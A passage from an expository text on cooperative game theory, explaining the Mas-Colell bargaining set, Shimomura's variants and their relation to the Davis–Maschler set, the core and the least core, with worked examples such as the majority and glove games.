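Suppose that one player, say player 3, gets 1/2 or more. Players 1 and 2 can then gain x(3) together by leaving. To keep player 3 from recruiting either of them, player 1 must gain at least x(2) and player 2 at least x(1). These amounts add up to 1 − x(3), which is at most x(3), so the pair can divide its gain to meet both requirements and has a justified objection.

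No proposal with a negative payoff is in the Mas-Colell set. If one player gets less than 0, another gets more than 1/2, and the linear program again produces a justified objection. The Mas-Colell set of the majority game therefore consists of all divisions in which each player gets less than 1/2.

The imputations form a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The Mas-Colell set is the interior of the smaller triangle whose corners are the midpoints of the sides, and it covers a quarter of the area. The Davis–Maschler set contains only the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

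The proposal (0.25, 0.3, 0.45) shows why the two versions differ. In the Davis–Maschler version, player 1 has a justified objection against player 3. Player 1 joins player 2, gives player 2 a raise of 0.3 and keeps a gain of 0.15. Player 3 cannot match the raise, because players 2 and 3 have an excess of only 0.25, and under this definition player 3 may not approach player 1. In Mas-Colell's version, player 3 may approach player 1 and can offer more than the gain of 0.15, because players 1 and 3 have an excess of 0.3. For an objection by players 1 and 2 to withstand such offers, player 1 must gain at least 0.3 and player 2 at least 0.25, but they have only 0.45 to share.

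At (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), players 1 and 2 together gain 0.5 by leaving, which is just enough to make them both safe from player 3. Player 1 needs 0.3 of the gain and player 2 needs 0.2, so their only justified objection is to take 1/2 each.

The set is not closed, meaning that a sequence of proposals in the set can approach one outside it. The proposals (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and (0.499, 0.499, 0.002) belong to the set, as do those further along the same line, but their limit (1/2, 1/2, 0) does not. Players 2 and 3 can object to the limit by taking 1/2 each. Player 2 gains nothing, which the definition allows, and player 3 gains 1/2. To win over either of them, player 1 would have to offer more than 1/2 while keeping at least 1/2.

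The calculation is similar in games without this symmetry. In the game of Greco and colleagues from the previous section, the pairs earn 20, 30 and 40, and all three players together earn 42. The excesses of the pairs always add up to 6, so by the same argument as above, a proposal is in the Mas-Colell set exactly when each excess is below 3, that is, when x(1) is below 5, x(2) below 15 and x(3) below 25. These proposals form a triangle. Its centre, (4, 14, 24), gives each pair an excess of 2 and is the only member of the Davis–Maschler set.

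### The glove game

At an imputation x in the glove game, only two coalitions can have a positive excess. Players 1 and 2 have an excess of x(3), and players 1 and 3 have an excess of x(2). Both coalitions contain player 1, who owns the left glove. Setting d(1) to the larger excess and the other gains to 0 satisfies all the conditions, so there is a justified objection whenever player 2 or player 3 gets a positive amount. The only imputation in the Mas-Colell set is therefore (1, 0, 0), as in the Davis–Maschler set and the core.

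At (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), for example, players 1 and 2 can object by taking 3/4 and 1/4. Player 3 cannot counter with player 1, because player 1 would need at least 3/4 and player 3 at least 1/4, leaving nothing for either to gain. Player 3 can counter the same pair's objection in the opening section, where they take 0.65 and 0.35. Player 2's share of the gain does not protect the pair, because player 3 also holds a right glove and needs only player 1 to counter.

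The same kind of objection works in any game, at any proposal outside the core, if one player belongs to every coalition with a positive excess. When that player takes the whole gain, no other coalition can offer them enough. The majority game has no such player at the equal split, because all three pairs have a positive excess and no player belongs to all of them.

Allowing negative payoffs does not enlarge the Mas-Colell set in the glove game either. Apartsin and Holzman (2003), in *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games*, report that the set equals the core whenever each trader owns one unit of one good.

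### The set is never empty in a TU game

Like the Davis–Maschler set, the Mas-Colell set can be shown to be non-empty using the prekernel. The prekernel is the set of preimputations at which s(i, j) = s(j, i) for every pair of players i and j, where s(i, j) is the largest excess of any coalition that contains i but not j. Suppose that x is in the prekernel but some coalition S has a justified objection to x with gains d.

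1. The excess of S is E, the largest in the game, and the gains add up to E. Since E is positive and e(N) = 0, S is not the grand coalition.
2. Choose a player j in S who gains from the objection and a player i outside S. Since S contains j but not i, s(j, i) = E.
3. Because x is in the prekernel, s(i, j) is also E, so some coalition T with i and without j has excess E.
4. The members of T gain less than E from the objection, because part of the total goes to j. So e(T) > d(T), and T can reply.

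This contradicts the assumption that the objection was justified, so the whole prekernel lies in the Mas-Colell set. The prekernel is never empty, so every TU game has a nonempty Mas-Colell set. Einy, Monderer and Moreno (1998), in *The least core, kernel and bargaining sets of large games*, credit Mas-Colell with this observation for finite games and extend it to certain games with countably many players. In a superadditive game, every member of the prekernel is an imputation, so the Mas-Colell set contains at least one proposal that gives each player at least what they could earn alone.

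The result also covers games without imputations. The Davis–Maschler set is empty in these games, but the members of the Mas-Colell set may be hard to defend as stable outcomes. In the opening section's example, two players earn 1 each alone but only 1 together. The Mas-Colell set consists of all divisions in which both get more than 0, because each can answer the other's departure by leaving too, even though both would do better alone. At (1, 0), player 2 has a justified objection because player 1 already gets 1 and would gain nothing by leaving.

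The least core gives a different proof that the set is non-empty. It consists of the preimputations that make the largest excess of any coalition other than N as small as possible. *On the least core and the mas-colell bargaining set* shows that all of them belong to the Mas-Colell set. The linear program gives a short proof for finite games. Suppose that x has a justified objection with gains d, which add up to E. Pay each player that gain on top of x, and then collect E back from all n players in equal parts. The new payoff of player i is

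x(i) + d(i) − E/n.

These payoffs again add up to v(N). The gains lower the excess of T by d(T), which is at least e(T), so the excess falls to at most 0. The equal contributions then raise it by |T|·E/n, where |T| is the number of players in T. This increase is less than E for every coalition other than N, so the new excess of each such coalition is below E. Therefore x did not minimize the largest excess and was not in the least core.

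For example, in the majority game at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the justified objection has gains (0.3, 0.2, 0), so E = 0.5 and each player contributes 1/6. The result is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the only point in the game's least core. Finding a point in the least core takes one linear program, so finding a member of the Mas-Colell set takes at most one.

### How large the set can be

According to Shimomura, Mas-Colell remarked in 1989 that the set "can be quite large" for many games. For TU games, the linear program explains why. A proposal outside the core belongs to the set when the minimum of d(N) is larger than E. A small enough change in the proposal changes both numbers only slightly, so the inequality still holds. Therefore, all preimputations close enough to a member outside the core are also in the set.

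If the core is empty, the Mas-Colell set has as many dimensions as the space of all preimputations and is never closed. The Davis–Maschler set is always closed and may consist of a single point, as in the majority game. Shimomura concludes that the Mas-Colell set by itself does not select stable payoffs.

Some of the additional proposals give a player less than that player could earn alone, even in superadditive games. One of them is (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −0.2) in the previous section's majority game with a fourth player who contributes nothing. The largest excess is 0.4, which each of the three coalitions of player 4 and two others can reach. In a justified objection, each of these coalitions would have to receive the entire gain of 0.4. Player 4 is their only common member and would therefore have to take all of it. But then players 1 and 2, who have an excess of 0.2 as a pair, could reply, so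 no objection is justified.

The set can also be large when the core is not empty. Apartsin and Holzman study a market with four goods, where a bundle with one unit of each good is worth 1. Traders 1 to 6 each own two of the first three goods, one unit of each, with two traders for each pair of goods. Traders 7, 8 and 9 each own one unit of the fourth good. There are four units of each of the first three goods but only three of the fourth, so the traders together earn 3. The core contains only the division that gives traders 7, 8 and 9 a payoff of 1 each and the others nothing. The Davis–Maschler set is the line segment from this division to the one that gives traders 1 to 6 a payoff of 1/2 each.

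Apartsin and Holzman have not fully computed the Mas-Colell set of this market, but they know that it is much larger. For instance, it contains the division in which traders 1, 3 and 5 get 0.4 each, traders 2, 4 and 6 get 0.6 each, and traders 7, 8 and 9 get nothing. Each of the first two groups contains one trader for each combination of goods, so either can earn 2 with any two of traders 7, 8 and 9, who own the fourth good. A coalition of traders 1, 3 and 5 with two owners has an excess of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, the largest in the game. Since any two owners are enough, none is indispensable, and a justified objection would have to give the entire gain to traders 1, 3 and 5. Traders 2, 4 and 6 could then reply by joining two of the owners, because that coalition has an excess of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 and its members gain nothing from the objection.

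## Shimomura's modification: everyone who takes part must gain

At the proposal (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in the glove game, Mas-Colell's definition lets players 1 and 2 object by taking 3/4 and 1/4. Player 1 gets the whole gain, while player 2 gets the same payoff as in the proposal and so has no reason to join or refuse. In 1997 Ken-Ichi Shimomura required every member of an objecting coalition to gain. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* mentions this change only in brackets. The change gives the glove game many more solutions, including one in which the owner of the only left glove gets nothing, even though in a TU game player 1 could meet the new requirement by passing a tiny amount to player 2.

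### The definition and its two variants

Izquierdo and Rafels (2010), in *On the coincidence between the Shimomura's bargaining sets and the core*, report three changes that Shimomura made to Lin Zhou's bargaining set and carried over to Mas-Colell's:

- The grand coalition forms, so the players divide v(N).
- A proposal must give each player at least what that player can earn alone.
- Players join an objection or a counterobjection only if it makes them strictly better off.

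Mas-Colell's set is already defined for the grand coalition, so only the other two changes affect it. Let x be an imputation. An objection to x is a coalition S with a division y of v(S) that gives every member more than x does. A counterobjection is a coalition T with a division z of v(T) that gives members who are also in S more than y does, and its other members more than x does. The set consists of the imputations for which every objection has a counterobjection.

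In his 2021 paper, Shimomura defines the Mas-Colell bargaining set differently. An objection must still make every member better off, but a counter-objection only has to leave no member worse off, as in Davis and Maschler's definition.

| | Mas-Colell 1989 | Shimomura 1997 | Shimomura 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | preimputations | imputations | imputations |
| Objection | nobody loses, somebody gains | everybody gains | everybody gains |
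| Reply | nobody loses, somebody gains | everybody gains | nobody loses |

The 2021 variant has a weakness when a player contributes nothing. Suppose such a player joins the glove game as player 4, and the proposal is (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives everything to one owner of a right glove. Players 1 and 2 can object by taking 1/2 each, but player 4 can counter by staying alone at 0, which hurts nobody. Players 1 and 2 can prevent this by including player 4 in the objection, but then they have to give player 4 something, and the two of them can counter their own objection by leaving player 4 out. The proposal therefore belongs to the set, as does every other imputation that gives player 4 nothing. Shimomura uses this definition as a starting point for smaller sets, in which counters must meet stricter conditions.

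From here on, "the Shimomura version" means the definition of 1997, with strict gains on both sides.

### Only the change to objections matters

In a TU game, requiring everyone in T to gain does not change which coalitions can reply. Any coalition that can reply under Mas-Colell's definition has something left over after the minimum payments, and it can divide this among all its members instead of giving it to one.

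An objecting coalition can spread its gain in the same way, but this may let someone counter an objection that nobody could counter before. Whatever one member receives comes out of another's gain, and the member who gives it up becomes easier to lure away.

In TU games, fewer objections survive and the replies are the same as before, so the Shimomura version contains every imputation in Mas-Colell's set and possibly more. Shimomura points out that in general, neither pair of definitions implies the other, because requiring strict gains also restricts replies. Suppose that players 2 and 3 can attain only one outcome, which gives player 2 exactly what an objection offers and player 3 more than the proposal. This is a valid reply under Mas-Colell's definition, but not under Shimomura's if player 3 cannot transfer any of the gain to player 2.

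### The glove game

The proposal (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) gives players 1 and 2 a total of 0.8, which is 0.2 less than the 1 they can earn together. The same is true of players 1 and 3.

Under Mas-Colell's rule, players 1 and 2 have a justified objection in which they take 0.8 and 0.2, because player 3 can match player 1's 0.8 but not beat it.

Under Shimomura's rule, player 2 must get more than 0.2. If player 1 takes 0.79 and player 2 takes 0.21, player 3 can offer player 1 0.795 and keep 0.205, and both gain. More generally, if player 2 gets 0.2 + t and player 1 gets 0.8 − t, player 3 can offer player 1 0.8 − t/2 and keep 0.2 + t/2. Player 3 can therefore counter every objection by players 1 and 2, and player 2 can likewise counter every objection by players 1 and 3. No other coalition can object, so (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) belongs to the set.

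The same argument works for every division (1 − 2a, a, a) with a between 0 and 1/2. It fails whenever players 2 and 3 get different amounts. At (0.6, 0.15, 0.25), players 1 and 2 can gain 0.25 in total, while players 1 and 3 can gain only 0.15. Players 1 and 2 can take 0.8 and 0.2, so both gain. Player 3 cannot match player 1's 0.8 and still keep 0.25. In general, player 1 leaves with whichever of players 2 and 3 gets less, and gives that partner part of the difference between their amounts.

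The solution is therefore the line segment from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1/2, 1/2), whereas the core, the Davis–Maschler set and Mas-Colell's set contain only (1, 0, 0). It is hard to accept (0, 1/2, 1/2) as a stable outcome, because player 1 can offer player 2 slightly more than 1/2 and keep almost 1/2. Player 3's counteroffer breaks up this coalition but makes player 1 even better off, so player 1 has no reason to go back to (0, 1/2, 1/2).

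### The majority game

In the majority game, Mas-Colell's set consists of the divisions that give each player less than 1/2. Shimomura's version adds only the points (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2).

At (1/2, 1/2, 0), players 2 and 3 could previously object by taking 1/2 each, even though player 2 gained nothing. Now player 2 must get more, say 0.52, which leaves 0.48 for player 3. Player 1 can then offer 0.49 to player 3 and keep 0.51. An objection by players 1 and 3 can be countered in the same way, because player 2 can offer player 3 more.

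No other division joins the set. Suppose that player 3 gets 1/2 or more. To be safe from player 3, player 1 must gain at least x(2) and player 2 at least x(1), and they can gain x(3) in total. If x(3) is above 1/2, they have more than they need, so they can make sure that both gain. If x(3) is exactly 1/2, their gains must be exactly x(2) and x(1), which are both positive unless the proposal gives one of the two players 0. At (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), for example, the objection in which players 1 and 2 take 1/2 each gives both of them more, so it remains justified.

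The set now consists of the interior of a triangle and its three corners. The 2021 variant also includes the rest of the sides. Under that variant, player 3 can counter the objection at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) by offering player 1 the same 1/2 and keeping 1/2, because a counter-objection need not make anyone better off. In the three-player glove game, the two variants give the same segment.

### A test based on ties

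In each example, two coalitions tie for the largest excess, and neither contains the other. The total gain in a justified objection equals the largest excess E, as in Mas-Colell's version. If another coalition T also has excess E, its members must receive the entire gain, because T could otherwise reply. In Shimomura's version, everyone in the objecting coalition S gains, so S must lie inside every coalition with excess E.

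One can therefore test an imputation outside the core by listing the coalitions with the largest excess and finding the players who belong to all of them. If these players do not form a coalition with that same excess, the imputation is in the set. At (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in the glove game, {1, 2} and {1, 3} tie for the largest excess and share only player 1, who earns nothing alone. At (1/2, 1/2, 0) in the majority game, {1, 3} and {2, 3} tie and share only player 3, who also earns nothing alone. Both imputations are therefore in the set.

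If the common players do form a coalition S with excess E, only S can have a justified objection. One linear program then settles the question. It looks for gains that make the number δ as large as possible, subject to

- d(S) = E, with d(i) = 0 for every player outside S
- d(i) ≥ δ for every member of S
- d(T) ≥ e(T) for every coalition T

The proposal is outside the set if these conditions can hold with a positive δ.

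The test makes it easy to solve a family of three-player games that Shimomura uses in the 2021 paper. A player alone earns 0, each pair earns a, and all three together earn 1. The majority game is the case a = 1.

| a | Core | Mas-Colell's set | What the Shimomura version adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | nobody gets more than 0.6 | same as the core | nothing |
| 0.6 | nobody gets more than 0.4 | same as the core | three line segments, such as the one from (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
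| 0.8 | empty | everybody gets less than 0.4 | the same three segments |
| 1 | empty | everybody gets less than 0.5 | the three points of the majority game |

When a = 0.6, for example, (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) lies on one of the segments. Player 1 can gain 0.05 by leaving with either player 2 or player 3, but must keep the whole gain because, as in the glove game, paying one partner extra lets the other counter-object. There are no segments if a is 1/2 or less, which is exactly when the game is convex. *A characterization of convex TU games* (2012) proves a general theorem of this kind, which a later section discusses.

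### Markets with more traders, and how fragile the new solutions are

Izquierdo and Rafels also solve a market with two owners of left gloves, players 1 and 2, and two owners of right gloves, players 3 and 4. In the core, both owners of left gloves get the same amount α, and both owners of right gloves get 1 − α. The Shimomura version requires equal payoffs on only one side of the market. It consists of all divisions

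(α, β, 1 − (α+β)/2, 1 − (α+β)/2)

with α and β between 0 and 1, together with the divisions in which the two sides trade places.

One of them is (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6), where player 1 gets a third of what player 2 gets for an identical glove. Players 1 and 3 could earn 1 together instead of 0.8. If player 1 could keep the whole difference, they would get 0.4 and 0.6, and player 4 would have no answer. But player 3 must gain too. If players 1 and 3 take 0.39 and 0.61, for example, player 4 can offer 0.395 to player 1 and keep 0.605. Competition between players 3 and 4 to trade with player 1 therefore protects player 1's low payoff.

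These additional solutions are fragile in any TU game. Suppose that x is in the Shimomura version but not in Mas-Colell's set. Some coalition S then has an objection y that nobody can counter, although at least one member of S gains nothing. Now take a tiny amount from each member of S and give it to the players outside. The same objection y makes every member of S better off than at the new proposal. Replies become no easier, because members of S still require what y gives them and the players outside now require more than before. The new proposal is therefore outside the set. (If the change pushes a player below what that player earns alone, the new proposal is not an imputation, so it is outside the set anyway.)

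For example, moving 0.01 from each of players 1 and 2 to player 3 changes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.59, 0.19, 0.22). Players 1 and 2 can again take 0.8 and 0.2, but now both gain. Every proposal that Shimomura's version adds to Mas-Colell's set has excluded proposals like this one arbitrarily close to it.

The additions also depend on payoffs being infinitely divisible. Suppose the players of the glove game divide one dollar in whole cents. At (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), players 1 and 2 object by taking 0.79 and 0.21. To counter, player 3 would have to give player 1 at least 0.80 and keep at least 0.21. That totals 1.01, so the objection is now justified, even though everyone who joins it gains. Player 2's extra cent leaves players 1 and 3 only one cent to share, and they need two. For the same reason, (0.50, 0.50, 0) drops out of the set in the majority game.

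### Why strict objections are harmless in the player form

In TU games, the Davis–Maschler set is the same whether the objector's partners must gain or must only avoid a loss. *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (2014) requires them to gain and notes that this requirement agrees with Aumann and Maschler's original definition. Giving the partners a gain reduces the amount needed to recruit the leader, just as in the coalition form, but no counter-objection may include the leader.

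At (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in the glove game, suppose that player 1 objects against player 3 by joining player 2. Under the Davis–Maschler definition, the objection is justified whether players 1 and 2 take 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.79 and 0.21, because player 3 cannot include player 1 in a counterobjection and can earn nothing with player 2. In the coalition form, a counterobjection can include any player, so a rival can recruit the player who gave up some payoff to let the others gain.

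### When the set is non-empty

Shimomura (1997), in *Quasi-Cores in Bargaining Sets*, proves existence under a condition that he calls grand coalition zero-monotonicity. It requires that

v(N) ≥ v(S) + the sum of v(i) over all players i outside S

for every coalition S. In other words, the players cannot earn more by forming one coalition and leaving everybody else alone. Superadditive games and games with a non-empty core satisfy this condition, but so do some others. Suppose that there are four players and that every coalition of two or more earns 1. Two separate pairs would earn 2 in total, so the game is not superadditive, and its core is empty. The condition holds because one pair and two single players earn only 1.

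Shimomura's proof uses a slightly modified version of the quasi-core, an idea from Shapley and Shubik's *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences* (1966). That paper studies exchange economies in which traders' preferences need not be convex, meaning that a trader may prefer either of two bundles to a mixture of them. The core of such an economy can be empty, but if forming a coalition has a small cost and there are enough traders, there is an outcome that no coalition can profitably upset. In its simplest form, the quasi-core is the set of preimputations x at which no coalition other than N has an excess above some number ε. With ε = 0 it is the core, and with the smallest ε for which it is nonempty, it is the least core.

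*On the least core and the mas-colell bargaining set* needs no condition on the game because preimputations may give a player less than v(i). If only imputations are allowed, the least-core argument from the previous section still works under Shimomura's condition, provided that the players contribute unequally. Let x be an imputation that minimizes E, the largest excess of any coalition other than N. If E is zero or negative, x is in the core. Otherwise, suppose that some coalition has an objection with gains d that is justified, even if only in Mas-Colell's weaker sense.

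1. Pay out the gains as before, which leaves no coalition with a positive excess but makes the payoffs add up to E too much.
2. Collect E from the players in proportion to how much each has above v(i). The condition implies that together they have at least E above these amounts, so nobody falls below v(i).
3. If a coalition leaves out someone who contributes, its own members contribute less than E. Its excess therefore ends up below E.
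4. Now take a coalition T other than N that contains everyone who contributes. The players outside T get exactly v(i) and gain nothing from the objection. The condition then implies that e(T) was at most 0, while the gains of T add up to E. After the payments and contributions, its excess is again at most 0.

The result is an imputation whose largest excess is smaller than that of x, which contradicts the choice of x. So x belongs to Mas-Colell's set, and because x is an imputation, it also belongs to the Shimomura version.

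The contributions have to be proportional because equal ones could leave a player with a negative payoff. At (0.4, 0, 0.6) in the glove game, players 1 and 2 have a justified objection in Mas-Colell's sense with gains (0.6, 0, 0). Paying these gains leads to (1, 0, 0.6), and collecting 0.2 from each player would then leave player 2 with −0.2. Proportional contributions lead to (0.625, 0, 0.375), which reduces the largest excess from 0.6 to 0.375.

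If the condition fails, the set can be empty. Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 2 together, all three players together earn only 1, and every other coalition earns 0. At any imputation, players 1 and 2 can leave and share a gain of at least 1, and nobody can make either of them a better offer. Mas-Colell's set is not empty, but it includes proposals such as (0.75, 0.75, −0.5), which player 3 would do better to reject.

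The difficulty in this game is that the grand coalition should not form. If players 1 and 2 form one coalition and player 3 stays alone, (1, 1, 0) faces no objection. Zhou suggested in 1994 that a bargaining set might have to allow weak replies to be non-empty in every TU game. Shimomura's 2021 paper proves that this is unnecessary when the coalition structure can vary. Even if everyone in an objection or a reply must gain, and even with Zhou's restriction on which coalitions may reply, every TU game has at least one coalition structure with an efficient division in the bargaining set.

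## When one bargaining set contains the other

Holzman proved in 2001 that in every superadditive game, the Mas-Colell set contains the Davis–Maschler set. The definitions alone do not show this, because Mas-Colell's changes to the rules make replying to an objection easier in some ways and harder in others. Atay and Solymosi remark that the two notions of a justified objection do not even seem comparable. In the majority game, the Davis–Maschler set is a single point inside the Mas-Colell set, while in the glove game the two sets are equal.

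### A proof for TU games

We need to show that if a coalition has a justified objection to an imputation x, then some player has a justified objection against another. As before, let d(i) be player i's gain from the coalition's objection and E the largest excess at x. The gains add up to E, and d(T) ≥ e(T) for every coalition T. Any coalition S with excess E can raise this objection, and nobody outside S gains from it. S cannot be the grand coalition, because the grand coalition's excess is 0.

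Let i be a member of S who gains, and let j be a player outside S. Davis and Maschler require every member of S to gain, so i gives a small part of the gain to the other members. This produces an objection of i against j, which j can counter only through a coalition T that contains j but not i.

- If T includes members of S, they now gain slightly more than in the original objection. The original gains of T were already at least e(T), so T cannot match the new ones.
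- If T has no members in S, it has no raise to match, and under Davis and Maschler's definition it can reply if e(T) ≥ 0. But the original objection gave T nothing, so e(T) ≤ d(T) = 0. Such a coalition can therefore reply only if its excess is exactly 0.

We can use superadditivity to rule out this last possibility. If S and T have no member in common, v(S∪T) ≥ v(S) + v(T), so the excess of S∪T is at least E + 0 = E. S∪T could then also have made the original objection, with the members of T gaining nothing, which Mas-Colell's definition allows. We therefore choose S at the start to be as large as possible among the coalitions with excess E. Then no such T exists, player j has no reply, and x is outside the Davis–Maschler set.

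The majority game with a fourth player who contributes nothing shows why the size of S matters. At (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0), players 1 and 2 have a justified objection in Mas-Colell's sense when they take 1/2 each. If player 1 used the same coalition for a Davis–Maschler objection against player 4, player 4 could reply by staying alone at 0. The largest coalition with the same excess is {1, 2, 4}, which leaves only player 3 to object against. Player 1 can take 0.49, give player 2 0.505 and give player 4 0.005. To reply, player 3 would need 1.005 in a coalition with player 2, or 1.01 in one with players 2 and 4, but both coalitions earn only 1.

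In a superadditive TU game, the solutions therefore form a chain:

core ⊆ Davis–Maschler set ⊆ imputations in the Mas-Colell set ⊆ Shimomura version.

All four sets differ in the majority game, but in the glove game only the Shimomura version is larger than the core. Apartsin and Holzman describe the middle inclusion as "often strict". They also list two later variants of the player form, the reactive and semi-reactive bargaining sets, which lie between the core and the Davis–Maschler set.

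The proof does not assume that x gives each player at least v(i), so the containment still holds if the Davis–Maschler set is defined over all preimputations, as Apartsin and Holzman report. That is why (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −0.2), in which a player who contributes nothing pays the others, passed both tests in earlier sections except for the requirement that it be an imputation.

### When players cannot transfer payoffs

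For NTU games, Holzman also assumes that the game is non-levelled, which Peleg and Sudhölter (2005) define using two standards of efficiency. An outcome is weakly Pareto optimal for a coalition if the coalition cannot make all its members better off. It is Pareto optimal if the coalition cannot make even one member better off without harming another. A game is non-levelled if, for every coalition, each weakly Pareto optimal outcome that gives members at least what they can get alone is also Pareto optimal.

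Suppose two players can attain any pair of payoffs up to 1 each. The outcome (1, 0.4) is weakly Pareto optimal because player 1 cannot get more than 1, but it is not Pareto optimal because player 2 could also get 1. On a graph, the outcomes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) form an edge parallel to an axis, and the assumption rules out such edges. TU games have none, since a member who gains can always pass part of the gain to the others.

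The proof above needs the assumption when player i gives the other members of S a small gain. In an NTU game, i may have no way to do this. Consider three players with these possibilities:

- Players 1 and 2 together can give player 1 up to 1, but player 2 never more than 0.
- All three together can give players 1 and 3 a total of 1, but again player 2 never more than 0.
- No other coalition can give any member more than 0.

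This game is superadditive. At (0, 0, 1), players 1 and 2 have a justified objection in Mas-Colell's sense with (1, 0), because nobody can make player 1 a better offer. But if everyone who joins a Davis–Maschler objection must gain, no player can object, because player 1 needs player 2 and cannot make player 2 better off. Under that requirement, (0, 0, 1) is in the Davis–Maschler set but not in the Mas-Colell set. Under the 1963 wording, which requires only the objector to gain, player 1 would have a justified objection against player 3. The two wordings give the same set in TU games, but not in this game.

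In a non-levelled game, player i can make all the other members of S better off by giving up a little, so the rest of the proof still works. It follows that if such a game is superadditive and its Mas-Colell set is empty, which can happen when payoffs are not transferable, its Davis–Maschler set is empty too.

### Games that are not superadditive

Without superadditivity, the containment can fail even in a TU game. Suppose that players 1 and 2 earn 1 together and every other coalition, including the grand coalition, earns 0, so the only imputation is (0, 0, 0).

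At (0, 0, 0), players 1 and 2 can object by leaving and taking 1/2 each. In the coalition form, nobody can counter this, because player 3 gains nothing by leaving alone and no other coalition earns anything. So (0, 0, 0) is outside the Mas-Colell set. In the player form, player 1 can use the same coalition to object against player 3, but player 3 can reply by staying alone at 0, because a reply need not make anyone better off. Players 1 and 2 cannot object against each other, since neither can earn anything without the other. So (0, 0, 0) belongs to the Davis–Maschler set.

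Here {3} is a coalition outside S with an excess of exactly 0, which is the exceptional case in the proof. Players 1 and 2 would lose everything if they included player 3, whereas in a superadditive game they could do so without losing anything.

The disagreement disappears after an arbitrarily small change in the proposal. At (0.1, 0.1, −0.2), players 1 and 2 can still gain a combined 0.8 by leaving, but player 3 can now gain 0.2 by leaving too, which counts as a reply under Mas-Colell's definition. If player 3 objects by leaving alone, players 1 and 2 can reply by leaving together. The same is true at every proposal (h, h, −2h) with h between 0 and 1/2. An objection that withstands all replies would have to give players 1 and 2 a combined gain of 1 − 2h and player 3 a gain of 2h, a total of 1, but the largest excess is below 1. These proposals therefore belong to the Mas-Colell set, and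 they approach (0, 0, 0) as h shrinks.

Holzman proved that in every TU game the Davis–Maschler set lies in the closure of the Mas-Colell set, which consists of the set and all limits of sequences in it. The argument used for superadditive games also leads to this result. Suppose x is in the Davis–Maschler set but some coalition has a justified objection to x in Mas-Colell's sense, and let K be the set of players who gain from the objection.

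1. Each coalition with the largest excess must receive the entire gain, so it contains all of K.
2. Take a small amount ε from every player outside K and divide the total among the members of K. If ε is small enough, any coalition S with the largest excess after this transfer also had the largest excess before it.
3. Choose a player j outside S. Because x is in the Davis–Maschler set, j could answer an objection that a member of K made through S. As shown above, only a coalition T with no members in S and an excess of exactly 0 could provide this answer.
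4. The transfer took ε from every member of T, so T now has a positive excess. It can counter any objection by S, because S offers its members nothing.

Only coalitions with the largest excess can have a justified objection, so the new proposal belongs to the Mas-Colell set. Shrinking ε brings it arbitrarily close to x. Any proposal in the Davis–Maschler set but not in the Mas-Colell set therefore lies on the boundary of the Mas-Colell set.

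### The least core and the room around it

In *On the least core and the mas-colell bargaining set*, Ezra Einy, Ron Holzman and Dov Monderer proved that in finite games the least core lies in the Mas-Colell set, whether or not the game is superadditive. An earlier section gave one proof. A second proof, based on balanced families of coalitions, also shows how far a proposal can move from the least core without leaving the Mas-Colell set.

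Let x be in the least core, and let E be the largest excess at x of any coalition other than N. If E is zero or negative, x is in the core and therefore in the Mas-Colell set. Suppose E is positive.

1. No transfer between players can lower the excess of every coalition that has excess E. If one could, a small transfer of this kind would reduce the largest excess in the game, and x would not be in the least core.
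2. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, the players can then divide all their time among these coalitions. Each coalition works for some fraction of the time, and the fractions of the coalitions to which a player belongs add up to exactly 1. Coalitions that allow this form a balanced family.
3. Each coalition leaves out at least one of the n players, so it occupies at most n − 1 of them at a time. To keep all n players fully occupied, the fractions must add up to at least n/(n − 1).
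4. If a coalition that works for a fraction of the time earns that fraction of its excess, the players earn at least E·n/(n − 1) in total, which is more than E.

By the test from the section on Mas-Colell's definition, a proposal outside the core belongs to the Mas-Colell set exactly when the players can earn more in this way than the largest excess, so x belongs to the set.

Now replace x with any other preimputation and leave the players' schedule as it is. Some excesses rise and others fall, but the total that the players earn stays the same. Since each player works full time, one unit taken from a player adds exactly one unit to the total, and one unit given to another player removes exactly one. The players can therefore still earn at least E·n/(n − 1). When the core is empty, it follows that

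every preimputation whose largest excess is below E·n/(n − 1) belongs to the Mas-Colell set.

In the majority game, E is 1/3 and n is 3, so the bound is 1/2. In the three-player game of Greco and colleagues, E is 2 and the bound is 3. The bound describes the whole Mas-Colell set in both games. In other games the set can extend beyond the bound, because step 3 allows for coalitions that leave out only one player, and smaller coalitions make the total larger.

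The preimputations below such a bound form a quasi-core, the idea behind Shimomura's existence proof. For large n, n/(n − 1) is close to 1, so the guaranteed margin around the least core is almost zero. The theorem does not depend on this margin. Einy, Holzman and Monderer extend the theorem to a very general class of games with infinitely many players, provided no coalition is worth more than the grand coalition.

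Authors define the least core differently when the core is non-empty. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley originally minimized the largest excess among coalitions other than N, even if the result was negative. For two players who earn 1 together and nothing alone, this selects only the equal split, although every split with non-negative payoffs is in the core. Einy and colleagues use a definition under which the least core equals the core whenever the core is non-empty. The theorem holds under both definitions because the Mas-Colell set contains the whole core.

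In a superadditive game with finitely many players, the least core and the Davis–Maschler set always have a point in common, since the nucleolus belongs to both. But part of the least core can lie outside the Davis–Maschler set.

### A five-player game

In a five-player game, a coalition earns 1 if it contains at least two of players 1, 2 and 3, another 1 if it contains both player 4 and player 5, and nothing otherwise. The first three players are therefore playing the majority game, and the two groups gain nothing by cooperating with each other. The game is superadditive, and all five players together earn 2.

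The least core consists of the divisions (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, a, 1 − a) with a between 0 and 1, where the largest excess is 1/3. Unequal payoffs for players 1, 2 and 3 would give one of their pairs a larger excess. Giving players 4 and 5 more than 1 in total would do the same, and giving them less would raise the excess of a coalition containing them and two of the others. If player 4 got less than 0, the excess of {1, 2, 4} would be above 1/3.

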